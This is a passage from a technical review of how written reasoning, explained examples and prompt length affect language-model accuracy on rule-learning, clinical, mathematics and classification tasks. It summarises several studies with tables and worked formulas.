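| COGS | Turn a sentence into a formal notation of its meaning | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answering was more accurate than written reasoning by 5.10 points on average, roughly 30% against 25%, a relative advantage of 20.42%. Written reasoning was more accurate in only 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. Two more elaborate prompts did even worse. One made the model alternate between thoughts and actions and scored 8.02 points below direct answering, and the other had it imagine three experts in discussion and scored 9.64 points below. On COGS and List Function, where the number of examples can vary, the gap widened as that number rose from three to 15.

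The relative loss was largest on grids and symbols, although earlier research had found reasoning most useful for mathematics and symbolic problems. The results probably differ because a model doing a sum has already learned the procedure and only has to carry it out, whereas in these tasks it has to find the procedure first.

None of these examples contains an explanation, and Zheng and colleagues compared requested reasoning with label-only prompting, A(0,1) with A(0,0) in the earlier notation. They therefore measured the effect of writing out reasoning at test time, not the effect of explanations in the prompt. Most of the tasks are also not classification, since the model has to produce a list, a grid or a sentence rather than choose from a few labels. On ANLI, a classification task, the same kind of request raised GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points.

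Like the prompts in the study, an explanation-first prompt puts text between the examples and the answer and gets the model to commit to a reason that may be wrong. The size of the loss does not carry over to explained prompting, because an explained example can state the rule or show how to look for it, while the study's prompts left the model to find the rule itself. In natural language inference, the model also largely knows the rule before it reads any example.

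### Text between the examples and the answer

Zheng and colleagues first suspected that reasoning lowers accuracy simply because it puts a few hundred tokens of the model's own text between the examples and the answer. To test the effect of this distance separately from the content of the reasoning, they had six models write text unrelated to the task before answering.

| Condition | Order of the text |
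|---|---|
| Direct answer | Examples, test input, answer |
| Reasoning | Examples, test input, reasoning, answer |
| Recital | Examples, test input, sonnets or a countdown, answer |
| Moved reasoning | Reasoning, examples, test input, answer |

In the recital condition, a model wrote out one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The recitals were about 150 to 1,200 tokens long, compared with 150 to 500 for ordinary reasoning on these tasks. Accuracy generally fell as the recital grew, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

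For the last condition, they collected each model's reasoning, had GPT-4o-mini cut out any final answer, and put the rest above the examples. The model then answered directly. Accuracy was much higher than with the reasoning in its usual place, though still below direct answering with no reasoning.

The recitals are good evidence that the distance between the examples and the answer matters, since a sonnet contains no reasoning about the grid of symbols that could mislead the model. The gain from moving the reasoning to the top is harder to interpret. The move brings the examples next to the answer, but it also puts the reasoning farther from the answer, where a wrong idea could do less damage. Either change could explain the gain.

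Distance cannot be the whole cause. On MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after reciting than after reasoning, even when the recited text was longer, so something in the reasoning itself made the answers worse.

### Finding the rule and applying it

A model that reasons about such a task has to work out the rule from the examples and then apply it to the test input. Zheng and colleagues tested the two steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN, again with six models. They first had a model state the rule after seeing the examples, then separately gave it the correct rule to apply to a test input. For List Function, the models wrote their rules as short Python programs, which the researchers scored by running them on all the available inputs. For MiniSCAN, Qwen2.5-72B judged the rules and agreed with human judges in 97% of cases.

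On both datasets the models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. On List Function, the share of items on which they succeeded at both finding and applying the rule was close to their accuracy with reasoning, as expected if reasoning consists of these two steps.

On MiniSCAN, the model succeeded at both stating the rule and applying it on only 5.32% of the items, yet its accuracy with reasoning was 16.65%. At least two thirds of its correct answers therefore came on items where it failed at least one of these steps.

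In some outputs, the model's answer contradicts the rule it wrote. In one List Function item, the rule was to keep the numbers after the first zero, and the input was 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule concerned numbers greater than the number after them, and it wrote a program to match. Running that program gives 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model answered 53, 40, 93, which is correct.

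### Two routes to an answer

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model which reasons reaches its answer in two ways. It states a rule and follows it, while still matching patterns without stating them, as it does when it answers at once. On their account, reasoning lowers accuracy because the stated rule is often wrong and because the reasoning text before the answer weakens the pattern matching.

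A small formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let q be the probability that the model states the right rule and applies it properly, and f the probability that it follows a wrong rule once it has written one down. Let p be the probability that the unstated route gives the right answer when the model answers directly, and p′ the same probability after a stretch of reasoning. If the routes are independent and a wrong rule always gives a wrong answer,

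accuracy with reasoning = q + (1 − q) · (1 − f) · p′

With invented values of p = 0.40, p′ = 0.35, q = 0.20 and f = 0.5, accuracy with reasoning is 0.34, against 0.40 for a direct answer. Without any loss from distance (p′ = 0.40) it would be 0.36, so in this case wrong rules cause more of the loss than distance does. If q rises to 0.50 and the other original values stay the same, accuracy with reasoning is 0.59. Explanations that give the model the rule, or a reliable way to find it, would raise q, and whether they raise it enough probably determines whether explained prompting improves accuracy on tasks like these. Zheng and colleagues did not test such explanations.

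They tested the account on the items that models got right with reasoning. They counted the items where the stated rule was wrong but the model's direct answer was right, and the items where the rule was right but the direct answer was wrong. The first kind was 7.5 times as common as the second on List Function and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN.

This suggests a second route to the answer, but a wrong rule can also give the right answer by itself. A program counted as wrong if it failed on one other list, even if it handled the test input correctly. Ruling this out would require applying the models' stated rules to the test inputs and comparing the results with the direct answers.

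### Labels from examples, and the rules models state

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did this for classification in *Beyond Prediction*. Each input lists seven or eight features, each rated low, medium or high. A hidden rule over at most four of the features determines whether the label is HELP or HURT. For example, an item might help only if its first feature is at least medium and its fifth is at most medium. The 48 rules were of three kinds: all the conditions must hold, any one is enough, or some minimum number must hold.

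The prompts had 100 or 200 examples. Liu and colleagues checked by enumeration that only one possible rule fit the examples in every prompt but one, which had 100 examples. Apart from that prompt, ambiguous examples can't explain why a model got the rule wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent on new inputs, averaged over the three kinds of rule. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Direct label | Model's own stated rule | Correct rule supplied, direct label | Correct rule supplied, reasoning |
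|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.7 | 52.7 | 83.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.0 | 53.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.3 | 51.3 | 70.7 | 99.7 |

The models stated nearly useless rules, although they had labelled new inputs fairly well from the same examples. On the same test inputs, following the stated rule would have changed between 32% and 39% of the labels that a model got right when it labelled directly. This supplies most of what was missing from Zheng and colleagues' argument, because the model cannot have produced those labels by following the rule as it states it.

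The last two columns matter more for explanations. With the correct rule in the prompt, reasoning raised accuracy for three of the four models, from an average of 81% to 99%. Reasoning evidently helps models apply a rule but does little to help them find one. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to reason before stating a rule, their rules did better in five of the twelve combinations of model and rule type, worse in five, and the same in two.

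The models mostly erred by listing too many features as relevant. They listed about seven, nearly all of them, and got the exact set right 0% of the time on average. When told which features were relevant, they wrote fully correct rules in 19% to 84% of cases if all the conditions had to hold, and in no cases for the other two kinds of rule. Explanations that only list important words may therefore not be enough, since a model may know which words matter and still not know how they combine.

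Giving the models both the features and their allowed values worked much better. But when Liu and colleagues added one wrong value to each feature's list, the share of correct rules fell in 11 of 12 combinations. For Gemma, it fell from 97% to 31% on the easiest kind of rule. The examples in the prompt were enough to expose the error, but the models often followed the written rule anyway.

They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on rules of the third kind. Training it only to state rules raised its share of correct rules from 0% to 96%, but lowered its accuracy at direct labelling from 64% to chance. Training it on both tasks together gave 97% correct rules and 98% correct labels. Rule-only training improved one ability while the other collapsed, which fits the idea that the two use separate routes.

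These results are for artificial features, and nobody can write the rule of natural language inference as a list of allowed values. But the pattern was similar on a real dataset of mushrooms, where accuracy was 73% to 96% for direct labels and 46% to 67% for stated rules.

### A lookup inside the model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced the unstated route to an answer inside three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models labelled short sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao copied internal states from one prompt into another that differed in a single sentence or label, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts' answers this reproduced.

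In their account, the model uses the examples as a lookup table:

1. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example's sentence into the model's internal state at that example's label.
2. At the test input, the model works out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.
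4. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, which offsets a bias towards recent examples.

Disabling twenty of the copying heads lowered the model's preference for the correct label by 0.74 nats (a unit of log-probability), while disabling twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. Replacing one example's sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer, but using a sentence of the other class changed the answer a lot. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule. If that is right, a model asked to state its rule has no rule to report and has to make one up, which would explain why the stated rules in the other experiments were so poor.

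The lookup also suggests how distance could do harm. Each copying head divides a fixed amount of attention among all the positions in the prompt. Gao and Gao give the share that goes to the matching labels as

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

where N is the number of labels in the prompt, n the number that match, L and S the head's scores for a matching label and for the first token of the prompt, and R the total weight of everything else. Suppose that n = 6, N = 12, e^L = 5, R = 4 and e^S = 20. Then m is 30/60, or 0.50. If a reasoning text adds 300 tokens with a weight of 0.05 each, R grows by 15 and m falls to 30/75, or 0.40.

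That is an extrapolation, since their prompts contained no reasoning text. The formula already failed when the number of examples rose from 12 to 18, because the heads attended less to the matching labels than it predicted. It describes one possible mechanism and does not confirm the sonnet experiment.

Gao and Gao also found that the lookup cannot handle some classes. No number of examples taught the models to sort words by their third letter or by whether their length was odd or even, because the models did not represent these properties at the point where they answer. Writing the class into the model's internal state by hand raised accuracy on such tasks from 50% to 71%. Written reasoning might have the same effect by spelling out a property that the model would not otherwise compute. If so, reasoning should help most where the lookup has nothing to match, as in the coin-flip task, and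 least where the model can recognise the class without it.

The same parts appeared in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and they still worked after instruction training. But the experiments used short sentences, mostly with two labels and at most 12 examples, so a model that has to build a whole grid may work quite differently.

### Clinical notes without examples

Reasoning also lowers scores on prompts that have no examples, so distance from the examples cannot explain every loss. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks built from medical records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Some tasks are classification, such as choosing a diagnosis, and others are information extraction or summarisation. The models either gave only the final answer or first solved the task step by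 step.

Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages accuracy, F1 and word overlap with a reference text. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Wu and colleagues also reworded the prompts in four ways for four of the models and found losses of similar size.

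Weaker models lost more on average. When Wu and colleagues grouped the models by their scores without reasoning, the average losses lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.973), but a few group averages can hide large differences between models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points, while a 70-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had trained further lost 8.7. The trend is also the opposite of some earlier findings on explained prompts and on subjective tasks, where weaker models gained most from reasoning.

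For four models, they also sorted the items by the length of the reasoning and compared scores with and without reasoning on the same items. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from about 5% on the items with the shortest reasoning to about 15% on those with the longest. Scores without reasoning fell much less, so harder items don't fully explain the larger loss. But the length depended on the model, and a model may write more after making a mistake. The sonnet experiment is better evidence on length because the experimenters set it.

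The errors in the reasoning fit the idea that a written mistake can lead to a wrong answer. In three difficult tasks, a judge model found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning texts and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' texts. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that models treated patients' past conditions as current. Wrong answers were more common when the reasoning contained numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, and accuracy fell less when the reasoning named more of the medical concepts in the note.

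Wu and colleagues did not test prompts with examples. A few example notes with explanations might teach a model to separate past from present conditions, since an explanation can state that distinction as a rule.

### Models that learned to reason in training

Asking a model to reason is different from using one trained extensively to do so. Six models in the clinical study have two modes, including a thinking mode in which they write out long reasoning before answering, even if the prompt asks only for the answer. The scores below allow a comparison that Wu and colleagues do not discuss at length.

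| Model | Answer at once | Asked to reason | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

Asking the models to reason lowered the scores of five of the six, while thinking mode raised all six scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Writing before answering therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy, even on these texts. The difference is probably that a model in thinking mode can drop a bad idea, whereas a model asked for a short piece of reasoning tends to go straight from its first idea to the answer. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to thinking mode lowered all six scores by 1.5 to 6.6 points.

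On the rule-learning tasks the gain was less clear. Zheng and colleagues tried three early reasoning-trained models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. Two of them, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7% and 13.5%, while four ordinary models that answered directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%. The third, DeepSeek-R1, is the most informative because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, one of the four. Accuracy in percent:

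| Dataset | V3, direct | V3, asked to reason | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC | 27.5 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| COGS | 30.8 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| RAVEN | 21.1 | 9.0 | 27.6 |
| Average | 26.5 | 12.8 | 26.8 |

V3's accuracy fell by half when it was asked to reason. R1 recovered the whole loss but was not clearly more accurate than V3 without reasoning. Training a model to reason would raise q in the formula above, since the model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Across the three datasets, the reasoning-trained models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones.

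These results date from early 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have been released since, so the low scores don't show how well current models can handle a hidden rule. The examples also had no explanations, and a written explanation of the rule may not help much if a model already checks the rules it comes up with.

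## Many explained examples, and models trained to reason

Most of the prompts described so far contained between four and sixteen explained examples. Explanations take up room, and older models could read only a few thousand tokens. Newer models can read 100,000 or more, enough for hundreds of explained examples. Many also reason at length on their own, so they may not need explanations to imitate.

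### Hundreds of model-written explanations

Writing that many explanations by hand would be slow, so a model usually does it. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, credit the usual method to Agarwal and colleagues. A model reasons several times about each training item without seeing its label, and the experimenter keeps only the explanations that reach the correct answer. Prompts filled this way beat label-only prompts over a wide range of prompt sizes. The filter removes explanations that argue for a wrong label, but those it keeps can still reach the right label through faulty reasoning.

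Honda and colleagues instead followed He and colleagues in having GPT-4.1 explain each item's known label, which takes one call per item. They compared eight explained examples with 100 or 150 on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In seven of the tasks, the model picks from a short list of answers, such as the nouns a pronoun could refer to. In the eighth, it sorts words alphabetically.

Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.0%. Other tasks would probably gain less, because Honda and colleagues chose these eight after the long prompt scored more than a point higher on them in a trial run. The long prompts did not help GPT-4.1 on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They also led to more answers in the wrong format.

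Accuracy was noticeably lower when they repeated the experiment without explanations, though this comparison does not separate reading explanations from writing reasoning.

### A written guide in place of the examples

With 150 explained examples in the prompt, the model has to process the same tens of thousands of tokens for every test input. Honda and colleagues instead have it condense them once into a short guide, or "cheat sheet":

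1. GPT-4.1 writes an explanation for each of the 100 or 150 labelled examples.
2. It reads them all, with an instruction to identify the ones it finds hardest to answer.
3. It writes a guide with specific points about the hard examples and leaves out whatever is easy.
4. For each test input, the prompt contains the guide, two explained examples that show the answer format, and the input.

The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent and the prompt length, averaged over the eight tasks and three runs. The retrieval methods pick eight explained examples for each test input.

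| Prompt | Accuracy | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |
| Eight retrieved, BM25 | 86.9 | 2,024 |
| Eight retrieved, cosine | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| Eight retrieved, Set-BSR | 89.0 | 2,329 |
| Guide and two examples | 90.0 | 2,036 |

The guide kept 2.9 of the 3.9 points with less than 5% of the tokens. It leads the better retrieval methods by only about a point, which may be noise because no task had more than 100 test items. Its practical advantage is that it needs no search at test time. Guides written by GPT-4.1 also worked for Gemini 2.0 Flash on most tasks.

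People can read and correct a guide, which is hard to do with 150 examples. On the pronoun task, the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous", but the guide encouraged common sense, and GPT-4.1 picked the more likely noun instead. When Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with an instruction against using common sense, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

Guides made from label-only examples also did about as well as the examples themselves. This is better than the result Liu and colleagues got when they asked models to state a hidden rule. But a guide can consist of many partial hints, and GPT-4.1 can fill in what is missing.

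### When more examples lower accuracy

The best evidence that too many examples can do harm comes from classification, using examples with labels but no explanations. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones (what a program should do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it should be). They retrieved up to 160 examples per test input by word overlap, giving rare words more weight.

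On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. With more than two classes, the Llama and Gemma models fell steeply, the GPT models did not fall much, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving at 160 examples.

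Part of the decline may come from worse examples, since the 100th most similar example resembles the test input less than the tenth. The models' priors also seem to matter. When Tang and colleagues relabelled one dataset to match a newer software standard, every model's performance peaked with fewer examples. They suggest the new labels are closer to what the models had learned in training.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports similar differences between models in text classification. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.84 in F1 without examples and gained little from them, while Llama 3.1 8B needed examples to learn the output format.

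Neither experiment shows what happens to explained prompts, which reach the same length with far fewer examples.

### Strong models on mathematics problems

Cheng, Pan and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (June 2025) that zero-shot reasoning matches or beats explained examples in recent open models, including Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters. All of their evidence comes from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

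Cheng and colleagues first corrected a scoring error. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as the prompt asks, and the program can pick up the wrong number. After the correction, zero-shot reasoning beat prompts with examples. Some of the gains that researchers had credited to explained examples therefore came from how the models formatted their answers.

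They then tried seven ways of choosing eight explained examples and corrected the scoring for every prompt. Most of these prompts did no better than zero-shot reasoning, and the few that did were ahead by about 0.2 points. Explanations written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better than the usual ones but rarely beat zero-shot reasoning. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference.

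Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples and that the examples mainly show the expected output format. "Ignore" may be too strong, because the examples changed many of Llama 3.1 8B's answers without improving them on average. The model got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times.

Even with the corrected scoring, explained examples still clearly helped some weaker models, including Llama 3.2 1B and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the original Qwen. The examples did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 1.5B, so a model's age and training seem to matter as well as its size.

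### Models trained to reason

Explained examples can do more harm to models that write long reasoning by default. In September 2025, Wang, Liang and colleagues, in *From Harm to Help*, tested three Qwen3 models and two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. For each test question, they retrieved similar questions and put them in the prompt with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

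All five models did worse with these examples than without any. On AIME, scores fell by 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. Poor explanations are unlikely to be the cause, because R1 is a strong model and two of the tested models had learned from its style of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues use the two factors from the first section, p(r | x, E′) for the reasoning and p(y | x, r, E′) for the answer, to explain where the damage occurs. Both factors depend on the examples, so the examples can mislead the model while it reasons and again while it turns its reasoning into an answer. From reading outputs, they describe two kinds of failure, in which the model either copies steps from an example that only looks similar or fails to adapt a useful method.

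One illustration of copying is less convincing than it looks because the copied step led to a correct conclusion. The test problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example in the prompt splits the same digits into two groups with sums near 18, for a different purpose. The model reused the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. Divisibility by 11 requires these two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the digits total 36, and it can't exceed 16, so it is 0. If the final answer was wrong, the mistake came from something else, such as forgetting that the last digit must be even.

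In the other, clearer illustration, the problem is to seat people in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example's method of listing the forbidden combinations would have worked here with groups of three. The model instead copied the example's rule that no two people may sit side by side.

As a first remedy, Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the examples in view and then removed them before it answered, which replaces p(y | x, r, E′) with p(y | x, r). This did better than the ordinary prompt with one example but still worse than no examples. Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the example's solution out of the reasoning:

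1. The model compares the example question with the test question and lists similarities and differences.
2. It reads the comparison and the example's solution, and writes down which methods carry over.
3. It reasons about the test question with only these notes in view, then answers.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests changes to its reasoning, checks them and applies the best one. The table compares both versions with two baselines that use no examples, a single direct answer and a majority vote. Accuracy in percent:

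| Test | Model | Direct | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
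| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

With I2S, accuracy is 0.1 to 6 points higher than with a direct answer, instead of lower. Most of that gain seems to come from the extra computation, because a vote among three answers, which Wang and colleagues consider a comparable effort, comes within 3 points of I2S on AIME and 0.2 on GPQA. On AIME, a vote among 32 answers beat I2S+ for all three models. I2S keeps the examples from lowering accuracy, but there is little evidence that they help. GPT-4.1 gained more, from 34% to 48% on AIME.

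In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results with more examples and with less similar ones. Their explanations were the worked solutions that come with the MATH problems. On geometry, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less hidden reasoning. It scored 65.1% with 64 examples, so the whole gain came between 64 and 128. The more recent gpt-5.2 stayed near 75% throughout. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not trained to reason in this way, tended to get worse as examples were added. The comparison starts at 16 examples, so it does not show that 128 examples are better than none.

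They also found that retrieving the most similar problems as examples worked worse than retrieving the least similar ones. But similar examples worked better for classifying bank customers' questions by topic. These results fit the idea that a reasoning model copies from examples that only look similar to the problem, and such copying may explain much of the harm Wang and colleagues saw.

To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the explanations with the one from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. The scores are multiples of 1/479, so these losses amount to six and twelve problems. Chung and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that the models take methods from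 the explanations, but the effect is small given that 127 of the 128 explanations were about the wrong problem.

### Classification, and models released in 2026

These mathematics results may not carry over to classification. In tests by Dhaini and colleagues, zero-shot reasoning beat every prompt that included explanations, on average, only on GSM8K, the one mathematics dataset. However, their four models date from 2024.

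The closest classification test on a model with built-in reasoning is in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B predicted from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. The score is the probability that a model rates a random person who develops dementia as riskier than a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The two models averaged 0.552 without examples, 0.563 with zero-shot reasoning and 0.648 with five examples explained by GPT-5.4. With the examples, the models mentioned cognitive tests in 99% of cases, up from 70%. The study didn't include a prompt with the same five patients and only their labels, so the gain may not come from the explanations.

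Su and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on thousands of records. Training on labels alone gave an average score of 0.734, while training to write an explanation before the label gave about 0.60. The same explanations did not lower the score when the label came first.

Examples barely changed how accurately a strong reasoning model compared research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that adding three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high.

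Tests of explained examples on models released in 2026 are scarce. For classification there is the gpt-5.4 experiment on psychological texts, in which Anglin and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and explanations changed the average by about zero. No published experiment seems to repeat this with reasoning switched on, or with the stronger models that followed. The nearest results come from other tasks:

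- *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) covers GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, which had to track positions on a graph and reply with one word from a list. The examples had no explanations, and the prompt told the models not to explain. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples, so examples can still teach a strong model a task it has not met before.
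- *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) covers base models, which have only learned to predict text. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised scores. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long the models reasoned, so the evaluation used none. Qwen3.5-35B managed well without them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse.

### What the tokens buy

A worked example shows how much explanations cost. Honda and colleagues estimate that a labelled pair from MNLI takes about 45 tokens. Suppose that a short explanation, like those He and colleagues asked for, takes 27 tokens, and that the model writes 27 tokens of reasoning when it imitates such explanations and 100 when it is simply asked to reason. Suppose also that the label takes 2 tokens, the request takes 10, and a token the model writes costs four times as much as one it reads. The last column gives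 the cost per test input in units of one token read.

| Prompt | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labelled examples | 405 | 2 | 413 |
| Eight explained examples | 621 | 29 | 737 |
| Eight labelled examples, request to reason | 415 | 102 | 823 |
| No examples, request to reason | 55 | 102 | 463 |

Explanations raise the cost by a factor of 1.8, close to the 1.9 in Honda and Oka's GPT-4o runs on SNLI. If the gains matched GPT-4o's on ANLI, which were 3.8 points from explained examples and 4.4 from a request to reason, each extra correct answer would cost about 8,500 units with explanations and 9,300 with the request. These figures are rough because ANLI's texts are longer than MNLI's, and the two methods cost about the same per extra correct answer.

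A model that writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning costs more than 4,000 units per input, whatever the prompt contains. The 216 tokens of explanation add about 5% to that, so whether they lower accuracy matters much more than what they cost.

Long prompts cost far more. In Honda and colleagues' experiment, going from eight examples to 100 or 150 raised accuracy by 3.9 points but added about 40,000 tokens per input, or roughly a million tokens per extra correct answer. On Boolean Expressions, at GPT-4.1's reduced rate for repeated text, the input for the whole test set cost $0.064 with eight examples, $1.196 with 150 and $0.065 with the guide. The runs took 158, 288 and 159 seconds, respectively.

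Much of the text in an example may also be unnecessary. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) deleted parts of an example as long as the output stayed the same, removing 65% of its characters on average across six models. They removed the prose first and kept most of the labels and formulas. The study had only two test cases, and the task was to turn programming requests into logical formulas, so an explanation in a classification prompt might be harder to cut.

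Having models reason more is not an obvious alternative in classification. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested ten models on five text classification datasets without examples in the prompt. Asking large models to reason typically raised their scores by 1% to 3%. Voting over several reasoning texts gave similar gains, and searching through a tree of them often gave none, though both could use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.
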